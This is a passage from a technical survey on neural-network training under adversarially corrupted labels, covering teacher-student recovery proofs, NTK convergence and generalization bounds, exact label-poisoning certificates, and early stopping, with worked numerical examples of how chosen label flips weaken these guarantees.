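Their experiments used five squared-ReLU neurons and an input dimension d of up to 100. The number of examples needed for reliable recovery was roughly proportional to d, even though every step reused the same data. With d = 10 and 10,000 examples, gradient descent converged fastest from the tensor initialization and did not converge when both layers were initialized randomly. *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy* (2018) takes the same approach with the cross-entropy loss.

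### Restricting the teacher or changing the loss

Li and Yuan (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation*, prove that SGD can recover the teacher's weights from an ordinary small random initialization if the teacher has a special form. Both networks have d inputs and d ReLU neurons, and neuron i has weight vector e_i + w_i, where e_i is the i-th standard basis vector and only w_i is trainable. The w_i must be small in both the teacher and the student, so each student neuron starts close to the corresponding teacher neuron, and only one of the d! perfect solutions is nearby.

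Even so, the gradient can initially point away from the teacher. Li and Yuan handle this by tracking g, the total length of the teacher's weight vectors minus the total length of the student's. In the first phase of training, g shrinks, although the weights may move in the wrong direction. Once g is at most 0.1, the inner-product argument from the single-neuron case applies. The descent direction's inner product with W\* − W then exceeds 0.03·‖W\* − W‖², so sufficiently small steps bring W closer to W\* on average.

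The theorem requires Gaussian inputs and d ≥ 100, and the allowed region is small. In the second phase, each weight vector is within 0.01 of its coordinate axis. The size of the matrix of all the w_i can still grow with √d, so the initial weights need not be close to the teacher's in the ordinary sense.

Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, change the loss instead. They first show what the squared loss does with Gaussian inputs. When all weight vectors have length 1, it equals a constant plus

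Σ_j c_j²·‖Σ_i v_i\*(w_i\*)^⊗j − Σ_i v_i(w_i)^⊗j‖²,

where w^⊗j is the table of all products of j coordinates of w, and c_j depends on the activation. The squared loss thus tries to match tensors of every order at once. For the ReLU, c₁² = 0.25 and c₂² is about 0.08, but c₄² is only 0.0066, so the fourth-order information that separates neurons has little weight.

In their experiments, SGD on this loss failed to recover the teacher even with fresh examples at every step. It succeeded when they kept only orders two and four, but they had no proof. They therefore designed a more elaborate loss G. For perpendicular teacher weights of length 1, its main part is proportional to

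Σ_i v_i\*·Σ_{j≠l} (w_i\*·w_j)²(w_i\*·w_l)²,

which is positive whenever two student neurons both overlap with the same teacher neuron. Another term rewards alignment with the teacher, and a third keeps the weights close to length 1. Ge and colleagues prove that every local minimum of G is a global minimum and corresponds to the teacher's weights, up to order, signs and a small error in length. SGD on G then finds them in polynomial time, and a separate regression recovers the output weights. The teacher's output weights must all be positive, and any label noise must average to zero.

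### How often ordinary training gets stuck

Neither result covers training an ordinary network with the squared loss. Safran and Shamir tested this case from 1,000 random starts for each network size, using teacher neurons with perpendicular weight vectors. When the student had as many neurons as the teacher, no runs ended at a bad minimum with fewer than 6 neurons, but 0.3% did with 6, 34.6% with 10, 80.3% with 15 and 94% with 20. Adding one student neuron helped, though 49.1% of runs with 19 teacher neurons and 20 student neurons still got stuck. With two or more extra neurons, no run got stuck at student widths up to 20.

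To prove that these endpoints were real minima, and not just points where training had slowed, they used computer arithmetic with guaranteed precision to verify that the gradient was almost zero, the curvature was positive in every direction, and the loss was well above zero. A true local minimum must then lie close by.

In the bad minimum for six neurons, five student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron, with a weight of 0.99 along its axis. The sixth has a weight of −0.60 along the remaining teacher neuron's axis, and the other five offset this with 0.31 each. The six weight vectors sum to 0.94 along that axis and 1.01 along each of the others, compared with 1 for the teacher. The network therefore nearly minimizes the first-order part of the loss, which has the largest coefficient.

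Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, show that the local minima fall into families by how many student neurons point away from their teacher neurons. Each family has its own loss level, and training runs end at these discrete levels. The analysis assumes a block-symmetric pattern in the weights, which they checked numerically.

They also ran 10,000 random starts with 17 teacher neurons. Gradient flow reached the global minimum in 13.09% of runs with 17 student neurons, 59.29% with 18 and 99.63% with 19. With 18 student neurons, no run ended with exactly one neuron pointing the wrong way, but 10.83% ended with three. The extra neuron thus removes the simplest bad minima but leaves some more complicated ones. The exact rates are less certain than the trend, because the paper's comparison of training methods reports only 77.50%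 for gradient descent with 19 neurons.

The teacher's weights also affect how often training succeeds. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues compared teachers whose neurons point in very different directions, teachers with random Gaussian weights, and teachers whose neurons all lie in a narrow cone (*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, 2026). They counted a run as successful if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. In almost all settings, students succeeded most often when the teacher's neurons pointed in very different directions and least often when they lay in a narrow cone. Success became rarer with more teacher neurons and more common with more input dimensions.

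These networks have biases, which shift the point where a neuron switches on. Training can also fail by pushing that point outside the range of the data, so that the neuron is always off or always linear on the training set. Sandbrink and colleagues found this failure more often when the teacher neurons were similar, while very different teacher neurons produced more bad minima inside the data range. Training the output weights faster and the biases more slowly raised the success rate.

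*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two neurons without biases, gradient flow on the expected loss leads to the teacher from almost every starting point. The result assumes that the teacher's two weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90° apart, and that the output weights are fixed at 1. The paper also classifies every stationary point at which neither student weight vector is zero, and shows that each is either a perfect solution or a saddle.

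If both student neurons start small, they first turn towards the direction halfway between the two teacher neurons, because that direction correlates most strongly with the labels. When the teacher neurons are at 90°, each student neuron grows to a length of about 0.76, and the pair approaches a saddle point where they coincide. The small difference between them then grows exponentially until they separate. For suitable small random starts, the time this takes grows only logarithmically with the input dimension.

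### What corrupted labels do to the proofs

None of these papers proves recovery under adversarially corrupted labels. Zhong and colleagues assume exact labels, as do the three papers from 2026. Ge and colleagues allow label noise with mean zero, and Li and Yuan allow gradient errors with mean zero. Some algorithms for learning several neurons tolerate arbitrary label noise, but they don't run gradient descent on the network's weights. The calculations below are original to this report and based on the formulas in these papers. They show which steps fail, but not that every training run would fail.

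The tensor initialization uses moments of the form E[y·p(x)], where p is a polynomial. If the adversary adds an error ξ(x) to the label, each moment shifts by E[ξ(x)·p(x)]. The adversary can place errors where |p(x)| is large, and polynomials of degree four get large quickly. For example, with z = u·x, the polynomial z⁴ − 6z² + 3 equals 163 at z = 4.

Suppose the teacher has k perpendicular ReLU neurons with unit weight vectors and output weights of 1. The adversary picks w₁\* and raises the label by 4.4 wherever |w₁\*·x| > 3.29, which holds for one Gaussian input in a thousand. This increases the fourth-degree moment along w₁\* by about 0.40 and leaves it unchanged in every perpendicular direction. The first neuron's contribution was −0.40, so it disappears from the tensor. The second-degree moments change by only about 0.05 along w₁\*, so they still give the correct subspace. Inside that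 subspace, however, the algorithm finds only k − 1 neurons, and sampling error determines the last direction no matter how much data is used.

If the adversary spreads the errors over all inputs in proportion to the polynomial, a root-mean-square error of ρ = 0.08 is enough to delete a neuron, compared with a root-mean-square size of 0.71 for the labels from a single neuron. Such a small error is enough because the fourth-order part contains only about 1.3% of the mean square of a ReLU neuron's output. For the squared ReLU, where the algorithm can use third-degree moments, deleting a neuron takes ρ = 0.33, compared with a root-mean-square label size of 1.22.

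After such an attack, the starting point may lie outside the convex region, so the theorem no longer guarantees recovery. Gradient descent could still find the teacher by luck, as it does from some random starts. Recovery is less likely with the designed loss G. Labels enter G only through fourth-degree moments, so the same attack effectively sets v₁\* to zero, but the theorem requires v₁\* to be positive. The global minimum of G then need not include the first neuron.

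**The convex region.** Suppose the start is good anyway. As with one neuron, the corruption term in the gradient means that the teacher's weights need no longer be a stationary point. If the corrupted loss still has curvature of at least m around the teacher, the single-neuron inequality becomes

corrupted gradient·(W − W\*) ≥ m·‖W − W\*‖² − ρ√M·‖W − W\*‖.

Gradient descent with small steps then gets within about ρ√M/m of the teacher, if the convex region extends at least that far from the teacher. Since m is proportional to 1/(κ²λ), the bound is much weaker when neurons are similar, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with k.

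Corruption can also change the curvature. With a smooth activation, Zhong and colleagues' formula for the curvature contains a term proportional to the difference between prediction and label, which is zero at the teacher's weights only when the labels are correct. For squared-ReLU neurons with output weights of ±1, corruption can reduce the curvature by up to about 2.4ρ, so the argument works only if ρ is well below m/2.4. An adversary who sees the whole training set can also make the labels in one batch depend on the inputs in another, which violates the proof's assumption that the batches are independent.

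Li and Yuan's proof has a similar weakness. If corruption adds a constant error of size b to the gradient, the guaranteed progress of 0.03·‖W\* − W‖² may disappear once W is within b/0.03, or about 33b, of the teacher.

**Zero loss as a test of success.** With correct labels, bad minima are a manageable problem for small networks, because only a successful run reaches zero loss. Huang and colleagues measured a success rate of 13.09%, at which 33 random starts give a 99% chance of at least one success. With corrupted labels, even the teacher's weights have a positive loss. In Safran and Shamir's experiments with 17 neurons, the average loss at a bad minimum was 0.027. Label errors with ρ = 0.23 give the teacher's weights the same loss, so you can no longer use the loss to distinguish them from a bad minimum.

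An adversary can even give the wrong network zero loss, and the teacher a positive loss, by replacing every label with the wrong network's output. For the bad minimum with six neurons, this requires ρ = 0.22, while the correct labels have a standard deviation of 1.43.

This kind of relabelling requires a much smaller ρ when two teacher neurons are similar. Suppose the teacher has two ReLU neurons with weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of 1, and the adversary relabels the data with the single neuron that best approximates their sum. This takes ρ = 0.42 if the weight vectors are 90° apart, but only 0.017, about 1% of the typical label size, if they are 10° apart. After this relabelling, a two-neuron student can reach zero loss with both weight vectors pointing in the same direction, and the labels contain no evidence that the teacher had two different neurons.

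## Very wide networks, which fit any labels they are given

A recovery proof needs training to end at the teacher's weights, which corrupted labels can prevent. A convergence guarantee only needs the training loss to reach zero, and for very wide networks one can prove that gradient descent achieves this whatever the labels are. The guarantee therefore still holds when an adversary flips labels, but the network then learns the flipped labels.

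### Why a wide network trains like a linear model

Take a network of k ReLU neurons,

f(x) = (1/√k)·(a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_kσ(w_k·x)),

where each a_j is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed, and each w_j starts as a random Gaussian vector. The factor 1/√k keeps the output at a moderate size however large k is. It also means that the neurons have to move very little. If each w_j moves by 1/√k in a helpful direction, each neuron changes the output by about 1/k, and together they change it by about 1. With 10,000 neurons and 100 input dimensions, every weight vector moves by about 0.01, while its length is about 10.

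Over such small distances, the output is almost a linear function of the weights (though not of the input). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler built a theory on this in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, published in 2018. If the output is linear in the weights, then training depends on the inputs only through the inner products of the network's gradients,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where ∇ is the slope with respect to all the weights. This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much a training step on x′ also changes the output on x. They proved that as the width goes to infinity, the kernel settles to a fixed function that no longer depends on the random starting weights, and that it stays constant during training.

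For the ReLU network above, K(x, x′) is x·x′ times the share of neurons that both inputs switch on. With infinitely many Gaussian neurons and inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, this gives

K(x, x′) = cos φ·(π − φ)/(2π),

which is ½ for identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Now take n training examples and let r_i be the residual on example i, the network's output minus the label. Gradient flow on the squared loss moves the weights along −(r₁∇f(x₁) + … + r_n∇f(x_n)). By the chain rule, the outputs then change according to

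dr/dt = −H·r, with H_ij = K(x_i, x_j).

If H is constant, the solution is r(t) = exp(−Ht)·r(0). The component of the residual along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). If the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive, every component goes to zero and the network fits every label.

### The convergence proof and its one use of the labels

Real networks have finite width, so H changes a little during training. Du, Zhai and colleagues showed how to control this change for the two-layer ReLU network in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019). They train only the inner weights and assume the following:

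- All inputs have length 1 and no two of them are parallel, which guarantees λ₀ > 0 for the infinite-width kernel.
- The inner weights start as standard Gaussians and the outer weights as random signs.
- No label is larger in size than some constant.
- The width k is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure.

With probability at least 1 − δ, gradient flow then satisfies ‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t)·‖r(0)‖². Gradient descent converges at a similar exponential rate if its step size is of order λ₀/n².

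The weights move little because the residual shrinks quickly, the residual shrinks quickly because H is stable, and H is stable because the weights move little. The proof avoids this apparent circularity by considering the first time at which any of these properties could fail.

1. At the start, H is an average over k random neurons, so for large k it is close to its infinite-width value.
2. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2, the residual shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2). No neuron moves faster than √(n/k)·‖r‖, so over the whole of training each one travels at most 2√n·‖r(0)‖/(λ₀√k).
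3. A neuron affects H only by switching on or off at some training input. To do so within that distance, its initial w·x must already have been close to zero, and few neurons start that close. For large enough k, the change in H is too small to bring the eigenvalue down to λ₀/2.

The eigenvalue would have to reach λ₀/2 before the second step could fail, and the third step shows that it never gets there.

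Labels appear in this proof only in ‖r(0)‖, the size of the initial residual, and it doesn't matter which label belongs to which input. H depends on the inputs, not the labels, so an adversary who changes only labels can't make λ₀ smaller. Flipping a label between +1 and −1 doesn't change its size either. The theorem therefore holds even when an adversary sees all the inputs and flips half the labels, in which case the trained network reproduces every flipped label exactly.

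An adversary can do slightly more when the labels are real-valued, because the width the proof requires grows with ‖r(0)‖². Suppose there are 1,000 examples with labels of size about 1, and the adversary replaces one label with 5,000. This raises ‖r(0)‖² from about 1,000 to 25 million, so the proof requires about 25,000 times as many neurons. A network of that width would still fit the label of 5,000.

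The required widths are very large even for clean data. If two of 1,000 inputs are only 1.7° apart, λ₀ is at most 0.005, and n⁶/λ₀⁴ is more than 10²⁷. Far smaller networks fit arbitrary labels in practice. Zhang and colleagues, for example, fit random labels with a network of 512 hidden units. The proof is therefore more useful for explaining why fitting is possible than for choosing a network's width.

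### A bound that does depend on the labels

A guarantee for new data has to depend on the labels. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues identified the property of the labels that matters for a wide network. Among all weights that fit the data, gradient descent on a linear model finds the ones closest to its starting point. If the network's initial outputs are close to zero, the squared distance it travels is

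yᵀH⁻¹y,

where y is the list of the n labels. This number is small if the labels vary smoothly over the inputs, as measured by the kernel, and large if similar inputs have different labels. Networks that have moved only a short distance from their starting point form a limited class of functions, which leads to a generalization guarantee. With high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most

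√(2·yᵀH⁻¹y/n)

plus a term of order √(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n). The theorem holds for any loss that lies between 0 and 1, equals 0 when the prediction matches the label, and changes no faster than the prediction does. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, the initial weights must be small, and the width must exceed a polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ.

Two training examples are enough to see the effect of a flipped label. Let

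H = [[1, 0.99], [0.99, 1]].

Up to a factor of ½, this is the ReLU kernel for two inputs 1.7° apart. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.99, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.01. If both labels are +1, then yᵀH⁻¹y = 2/1.99, or about 1. If the adversary flips one of them, it becomes 2/0.01 = 200. The weights now have to travel about fourteen times as far, since √200 is about 14, and the main term of the bound grows by the same factor. (With the factor of ½ included, the two values are 2 and 400, and the ratio is the same.)

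Flipping the label also slows training. The residual takes about 460 units of time to fall to 1% of its initial size when the labels are opposite, compared with 2.3 units when they are equal. Early stopping can make use of this difference. The convergence theorem still holds because the smallest eigenvalue, 0.01, is positive.

An adversary who wants to ruin the bound should therefore flip examples that have a close neighbour with the same label. But careless flips do almost as well. Suppose that each label flips independently with probability η. On average, yᵀH⁻¹y then becomes

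(1 − 2η)²·yᵀH⁻¹y + 4η(1 − η)·tr(H⁻¹),

where tr(H⁻¹) is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues. For ReLU networks the eigenvalues of H average ½, so their reciprocals average at least 2 and tr(H⁻¹) is at least 2n. Putting this into the bound gives a floor of roughly 4·√(η(1 − η)), which doesn't depend on n. At 1% flips the bound can't fall below about 0.40. At 7% it exceeds 1, and since the loss is never larger than 1, the bound then carries no information. An adversary who can choose the flips can do at least this much damage with about the same number of them.

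Arora and colleagues' experiments agree with the direction of this effect. When they replaced a growing share of the labels in two-class image data with random ones, yᵀH⁻¹y and the test error rose together. But the floor is more a property of the bound than of the networks, because a network can sometimes fit wrong labels with little harm to its other predictions, and a bound based on the total distance travelled doesn't account for this.

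If the adversary decides how to corrupt labels before the sample is drawn, the theorem still applies, but it bounds the error measured against corrupted labels. An adversary that sees the sample first can make the flipped labels depend on one another, so the theorem no longer applies.

### How one label affects one prediction

A wide network's predictions are simple enough that one can follow a single label through to a single test input. Suppose that training minimizes the squared loss plus a penalty of strength λ on the movement of the weights. From an initial output of zero, the prediction at a test input t is

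f(t) = c₁y₁ + … + c_ny_n, with c = (H + λI)⁻¹h,

where I is the identity matrix and h lists the kernel values between t and the training inputs. The coefficients c_i depend only on the inputs. Each label therefore has a fixed weight in each prediction, and the adversary can change only the sign or size of what that weight multiplies.

Suppose a test input lies on the same arc as the two training inputs from before, 1.7° beyond the first and 3.4° from the second. Without a penalty, the coefficients are about 1.04 and −0.05, so the network nearly copies the nearest label, and flipping that label reverses the prediction. With λ = 1, the coefficients are 0.33 and 0.32. The network no longer fits either label exactly, but it averages over nearby labels, so with more training inputs nearby, the correct labels would outweigh a single wrong one.

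### Certificates for a single training set

Because the effect of each label is explicit, one can ask whether flipping up to m labels in a given training set could change the prediction on a given test input. A certificate is a proof that no such flips could. Unlike a generalization theorem, it needs no assumption about the distribution of the data, but it covers only that training set and test input. It also guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so the prediction may still be wrong.

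A certificate is useful even if the attack has already happened. If at most m of the labels you received are wrong, a certificate for m flips covers the correct labels, so training on them would have produced the same prediction.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) gave the first exact certificates of this kind for neural networks. An exact certificate fails only when some set of flips would change the prediction. An earlier paper, *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024), used the NTK against an adversary who changes inputs. Changing inputs, unlike flipping labels, alters the kernel itself, so the earlier certificates relied on bounds on the kernel's entries and could fail to certify predictions that were in fact safe.

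The difficulty is that the adversary chooses the labels and training then responds to them, so one optimization problem sits inside another. Sabanayagam and colleagues consider networks trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), plus a penalty on the output weights. In the limit of infinite width, such a network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that uses the network's NTK. It predicts the sign of

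α₁y₁K(t, x₁) + … + α_ny_nK(t, x_n),

where training sets each weight α_i between 0 and a constant C. A larger C means a weaker penalty and a closer fit to the labels.

The training problem is convex, so a short list of conditions describes its solution exactly. Each training example is in one of three states:

- If y_i·f(x_i) is greater than 1, the example is safely on the correct side and α_i = 0.
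- If y_i·f(x_i) is less than 1, the example pulls as hard as it can and α_i = C.
- If y_i·f(x_i) is exactly 1, α_i can be anything from 0 to C.

Replacing the inner optimization problem with these conditions gives a single problem whose unknowns are the flips, the weights α_i and the states of the examples. It still contains products, such as a label times a weight. Since a label y is either +1 or −1, the product α·y is either α or −α, and a few linear inequalities can enforce both cases exactly. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints and some unknowns that must be 0 or 1. Standard software can solve it if it is small enough. The solution gives the flips that push the test prediction furthest towards the other class. If the prediction keeps its original sign even under those flips, it is safe.

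For n labels, the program has 3n yes-or-no variables, and in the worst case the time to solve it grows exponentially with n. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore chose data with very few labels. Most of their datasets are graphs such as citation networks, in which each node is a document and the task is to classify all documents from a handful of labelled ones. Most of the models they tested are graph neural networks, which also use the features of neighbouring nodes. They included a plain network with one hidden layer for comparison.

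On a two-class version of the citation graph Cora-ML, with 1,245 nodes and 20 labels, a budget of 5% allows one flip. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that are both correctly classified and provably safe. With one flip, it was 22.7% for the plain network and 79.1% for the best graph network. With four flips, none of the networks made any safe predictions.

Those figures are for an adversary who can choose a new set of flips for each test node. In practice a model is usually trained once, so the adversary has to choose one set of flips for all test nodes. A second program, with one extra yes-or-no variable per test node, handles this case. The table gives the minimum share of 50 sampled test predictions, correct or not, that stay unchanged under any single attack. GCN is a standard graph neural network.

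| Flips among 20 labels | GCN | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 37.6% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 17.2% |

The figures hardly change between three and six flips. The same plateau appears for many of the networks and datasets, and Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know why. The ranking of the networks also varies by dataset.

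With more classes, fewer predictions are provably safe and certificates take longer to compute. On the six-class citation graph Citeseer, GCN classified 66% of test nodes correctly, but only 10.7% were both correct and provably safe when an adversary could change 1% of the labels, and none were at 2%. Each exact certificate took between 1 and 30 minutes. In the two-class problems, a certificate for one test node took seconds to minutes, while the joint certificate on Cora-ML took 4.2 hours on average and, in rare cases, up to three days. The method is limited to graphs of about this size with few labels.

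### Sorting instead of searching

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, removed the search by making the penalty stronger. Suppose that C is so small that for every training example i,

C·(|K(x_i, x₁)| + … + |K(x_i, x_n)|) ≤ 1.

Then y_i·f(x_i) can never exceed 1, whatever the labels are. No example reaches the safe side, and setting every α_i to C is optimal for every possible labelling. The prediction is simply the sign of

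y₁K(t, x₁) + … + y_nK(t, x_n),

a vote in which each training label counts according to its similarity to the test input.

Finding the worst attack on a vote is easy. Suppose five training examples contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1 to the prediction, a total of 9. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the total falls by twice that amount. Flipping the largest leaves 9 − 8 = 1, which is still positive. Flipping the two largest gives 9 − 14 = −5, so the adversary needs two flips to change the sign. In general, the adversary should flip the labels with the largest contributions until the sign changes. This only requires sorting the contributions, which is fast even for large training sets, and the result is exact. The same method works for the squared loss, with the coefficients c_i from before in place of the kernel values.

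A network with such a small C no longer fits every label closely, which limits the influence of each one. Its prediction is proportional to what a single small gradient step from zero output would give. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, its accuracy stays competitive on CIFAR-10. They first passed the images through a pretrained network that had learned its features without labels, and they assumed that the adversary couldn't alter these features. The wide network on top had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so it was effectively a linear classifier. With 50,000 training labels, some test predictions remained certified for up to 1,000 flipped labels (2%).

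The paper's other contribution is about ensembles. In 2021, Levine and Feizi proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training one network on each part, and letting the networks vote, so that each flipped label affects only one network. If 700 of 1,000 networks vote for one class and 200 for another, the adversary has to change at least about 250 votes, so the prediction is safe against nearly 250 flips. This count assumes that a single flip can always change a network's vote, which makes it very pessimistic when each network is trained on many labels. An ensemble of 10 networks, for example, could never be certified against more than 5 flips.

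Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption with calculated bounds. For each network and each class, they bound how many flips it takes to make the network vote for that class. They then find the combination of changed votes that would overturn the majority with the fewest flips, by these bounds. This is a version of the knapsack problem (choosing items that reach a required total value with the least total weight), which they solve in time that grows with the square of the number of networks. On CIFAR-10, certifying one test image took from about 5 seconds with 50 networks to just under 2 minutes with 500.

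For networks trained with the squared loss, the effect of splitting the data depends heavily on the penalty λ. With λ = 100 on CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified image was safe against 219 label flips with 10 networks and 173 with 1,000. With λ = 0.1 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was safe against 356 flips with 12 networks and 82 with 1,200. The trend reversed on CIFAR-10 with a weak penalty of λ = 0.01. Each network then fit its labels so closely that a few flips could change its vote, and robustness grew almost in proportion to the number of networks. Splitting the data thus protects networks that fit their labels closely, but it can weaken networks that already average over many labels.

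### From infinite to finite width

All of these NTK certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a bound of order ln(w)/√w on the difference between the output of a network of width w and the infinite-width prediction. The bound holds with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as w grows. The expression ln(w)/√w is about 0.09 at a width of 10,000 and 0.014 at a million, but the bound also contains an unknown constant. As they point out, the theory gives only rates of growth, so nobody can yet calculate how wide a particular network has to be.

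A certificate for a finite network also needs a safety margin. An infinitely wide network's prediction is safe if its worst value under attack is just above zero, but for a finite network that value has to exceed the largest possible difference between the two networks' outputs, over every set of labels the adversary might choose. If the margin is too small, the certificate can't show whether the finite network's prediction is safe. None of the NTK results above gives this margin for an actual network, so they describe idealized networks that real ones approach as they get wider.

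### Bounding training itself

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) follows the actual training run instead of using the infinite-width limit. For each weight, it keeps an interval containing every value the weight could have reached under any permitted attack. At each step, it calculates the largest and smallest possible gradient, given that the weights may lie anywhere in their current intervals and that up to m examples in the batch may have wrong labels. It then widens the intervals to match. If all weights in the final intervals give the same predicted class, no permitted attack could have changed the prediction.

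A logistic classifier shows how quickly the intervals grow. With labels 0 and 1, flipping a label changes the example's gradient by exactly the input x. If every coordinate of x is at most 1 in size and the adversary controls 10 examples in a batch of 1,000, the average gradient for any weight can shift by up to 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, this shift alone widens the interval by up to 0.001 on each side per step, or 0.1 after 100 steps. The total growth is faster because uncertain weights make the later gradients uncertain too. Larger batches slow the growth by reducing the share of wrong labels.

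The method works for any network and any gradient-based training algorithm, and usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. But the intervals are much wider than necessary, because they cover the case where the adversary pushes every weight to its worst value at once, although the label flips that are worst for one weight are rarely worst for another. As a result, useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data. The bounds are especially loose for problems with more than two classes. They also get looser as the network gets wider, whereas NTK certificates become more accurate.

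The flip budget also means something different here, because it limits the number of wrong labels in each batch rather than in the whole training set. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues retrained a network's dense layer to adapt it to a rare condition in retinal scans. Each batch of 6,000 scans included 3,000 of the rare condition. When about 600 labels per batch could be wrong, the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before retraining. When fewer could be wrong, retraining provably improved accuracy even under attack.

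On MNIST, the interval method certified more than randomized smoothing only when the number of flips was small. Randomized smoothing averages over random label flips and applies only to linear models. The interval method never did better than Levine and Feizi's voting method, though the voting method needed 3,000 trained models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compared the interval method, applied to a single trained linear layer, with their sorting method, applied to the wide linear network, and found that the sorting method consistently certified more on CIFAR-10 features. When they used the interval method inside a small ensemble of finite networks, it certified considerably more than counting votes alone. They tried this only on CIFAR-10 and with few networks, because tracking the intervals for many flip budgets took so much computation.

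## Stopping early, or fitting the wrong labels without harm

Networks trained on partly wrong labels often predict well, even when they are wide enough to memorize every error. The two main explanations are that training may stop before the network has fitted the wrong labels, or that the network may fit them in a way that hardly affects its other predictions. Theorists have proved versions of both for shallow networks, but the first requires inputs in tight clusters, while the second requires inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

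### A cluster learns its average label first

Early stopping means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum. An example with ten inputs shows why this can help. It extends the previous section's example of two neighbouring inputs in a very wide network, and the kernel value is again 1 between each input and itself and 0.99 between any two different inputs. Eight inputs have the correct label, +1, and two have the wrong label, −1.

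The kernel matrix has one large eigenvalue, 1 + 9·0.99 = 9.91, for the direction in which all ten outputs change equally. The other nine eigenvalues are 0.01 and correspond to differences between the outputs. Under gradient flow from zero output, the network therefore learns the cluster's average label, 0.6, about a thousand times faster than it learns which inputs deviate from the average. By time 0.5 it outputs nearly 0.6 on all ten inputs, so it predicts +1 even for the two mislabelled ones. Their outputs turn negative only at about time 47. If training stops at any point in between, the network classifies all ten inputs correctly, including the two with wrong labels.

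Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak turned this idea into a theorem in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019). They train the inner weights of a shallow network with a smooth activation by gradient descent on the squared loss. The theorem assumes the following:

- All inputs have length 1, and each lies within a distance ε₀ of one of K cluster centres. The clusters are of roughly equal size.
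- The correct labels are numbers between −1 and 1. Inputs in the same cluster share a label, and the labels of different classes differ by at least δ.
- In every cluster, at most a fraction r of the labels are wrong, with r ≤ δ/8.
- The clusters are tight: ε₀ is at most of order δλ²/K², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix of the K centres.
- The width is at least of order K²‖C‖⁴/λ⁴, where C is the matrix whose rows are the centres and ‖C‖ is its largest singular value.

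After on the order of ‖C‖²/λ steps, with high probability, the network's output is closer to the correct label than to any other for every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre. This includes the training inputs, even the mislabelled ones, and any new input from the same clusters. Several clusters can share a label, so the classes need not be linearly separable. The required width depends on the number of clusters but, unlike in the convergence theorem for wide networks, not on the number of examples.

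An earlier draft of the paper shows where δ/8 comes from. If all inputs in a cluster are identical (ε₀ = 0), Li and colleagues prove that the outputs end up within 4r of the correct labels. The correct label is then the nearest one as long as 4r is below δ/2, or equivalently r is below δ/8. Early stopping isn't needed here, because a network gives identical inputs the same output and so can never fit the wrong labels.

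For labels of +1 and −1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. The cap is much lower with more classes, because all the labels must fit between −1 and 1. With ten classes, δ is at most 2/9, so the theorem allows less than 3% of the labels in each cluster to be wrong.

In the two-input example, the weights had to travel much farther when the labels differed. Li and colleagues prove that if two inputs lie within ε₀ of each other and their labels differ by δ, the weights must move at least a distance of order δ/ε₀ from a random start to fit both. Halving the distance between the inputs doubles this minimum distance. Learning the clusters themselves takes a distance of order √(K/λ), which doesn't grow as the clusters get tighter.

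### Fifty random flips and fifty chosen ones

The theorem allows an adversary to choose the wrong labels after seeing the whole training set. But it caps the wrong labels in each cluster separately, and an adversary limited only by their total number could concentrate them in a few clusters and exceed the cap there.

Suppose 1,000 inputs form 100 clusters of ten, with labels of +1 and −1, and 50 labels are flipped. If the flips are random, the chance that any cluster gets a wrong majority is about 1 in 5,000. An adversary needs six flips to give a cluster a wrong majority, so 50 flips are enough for eight clusters. If clusters hardly influence one another, a network that learns cluster averages will misclassify 8% of new inputs, although only 5% of the training labels are wrong.

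Early stopping does harm in those eight clusters. The average label in each is −0.2, so the network at first predicts −1 for all ten inputs, including the four with correct labels. With the kernel values from before, it would classify those four correctly by about time 18 if training continued. The training error would not reveal the attack either, because the network's predictions differ from four labels in each captured cluster, much as they would with ordinary errors.

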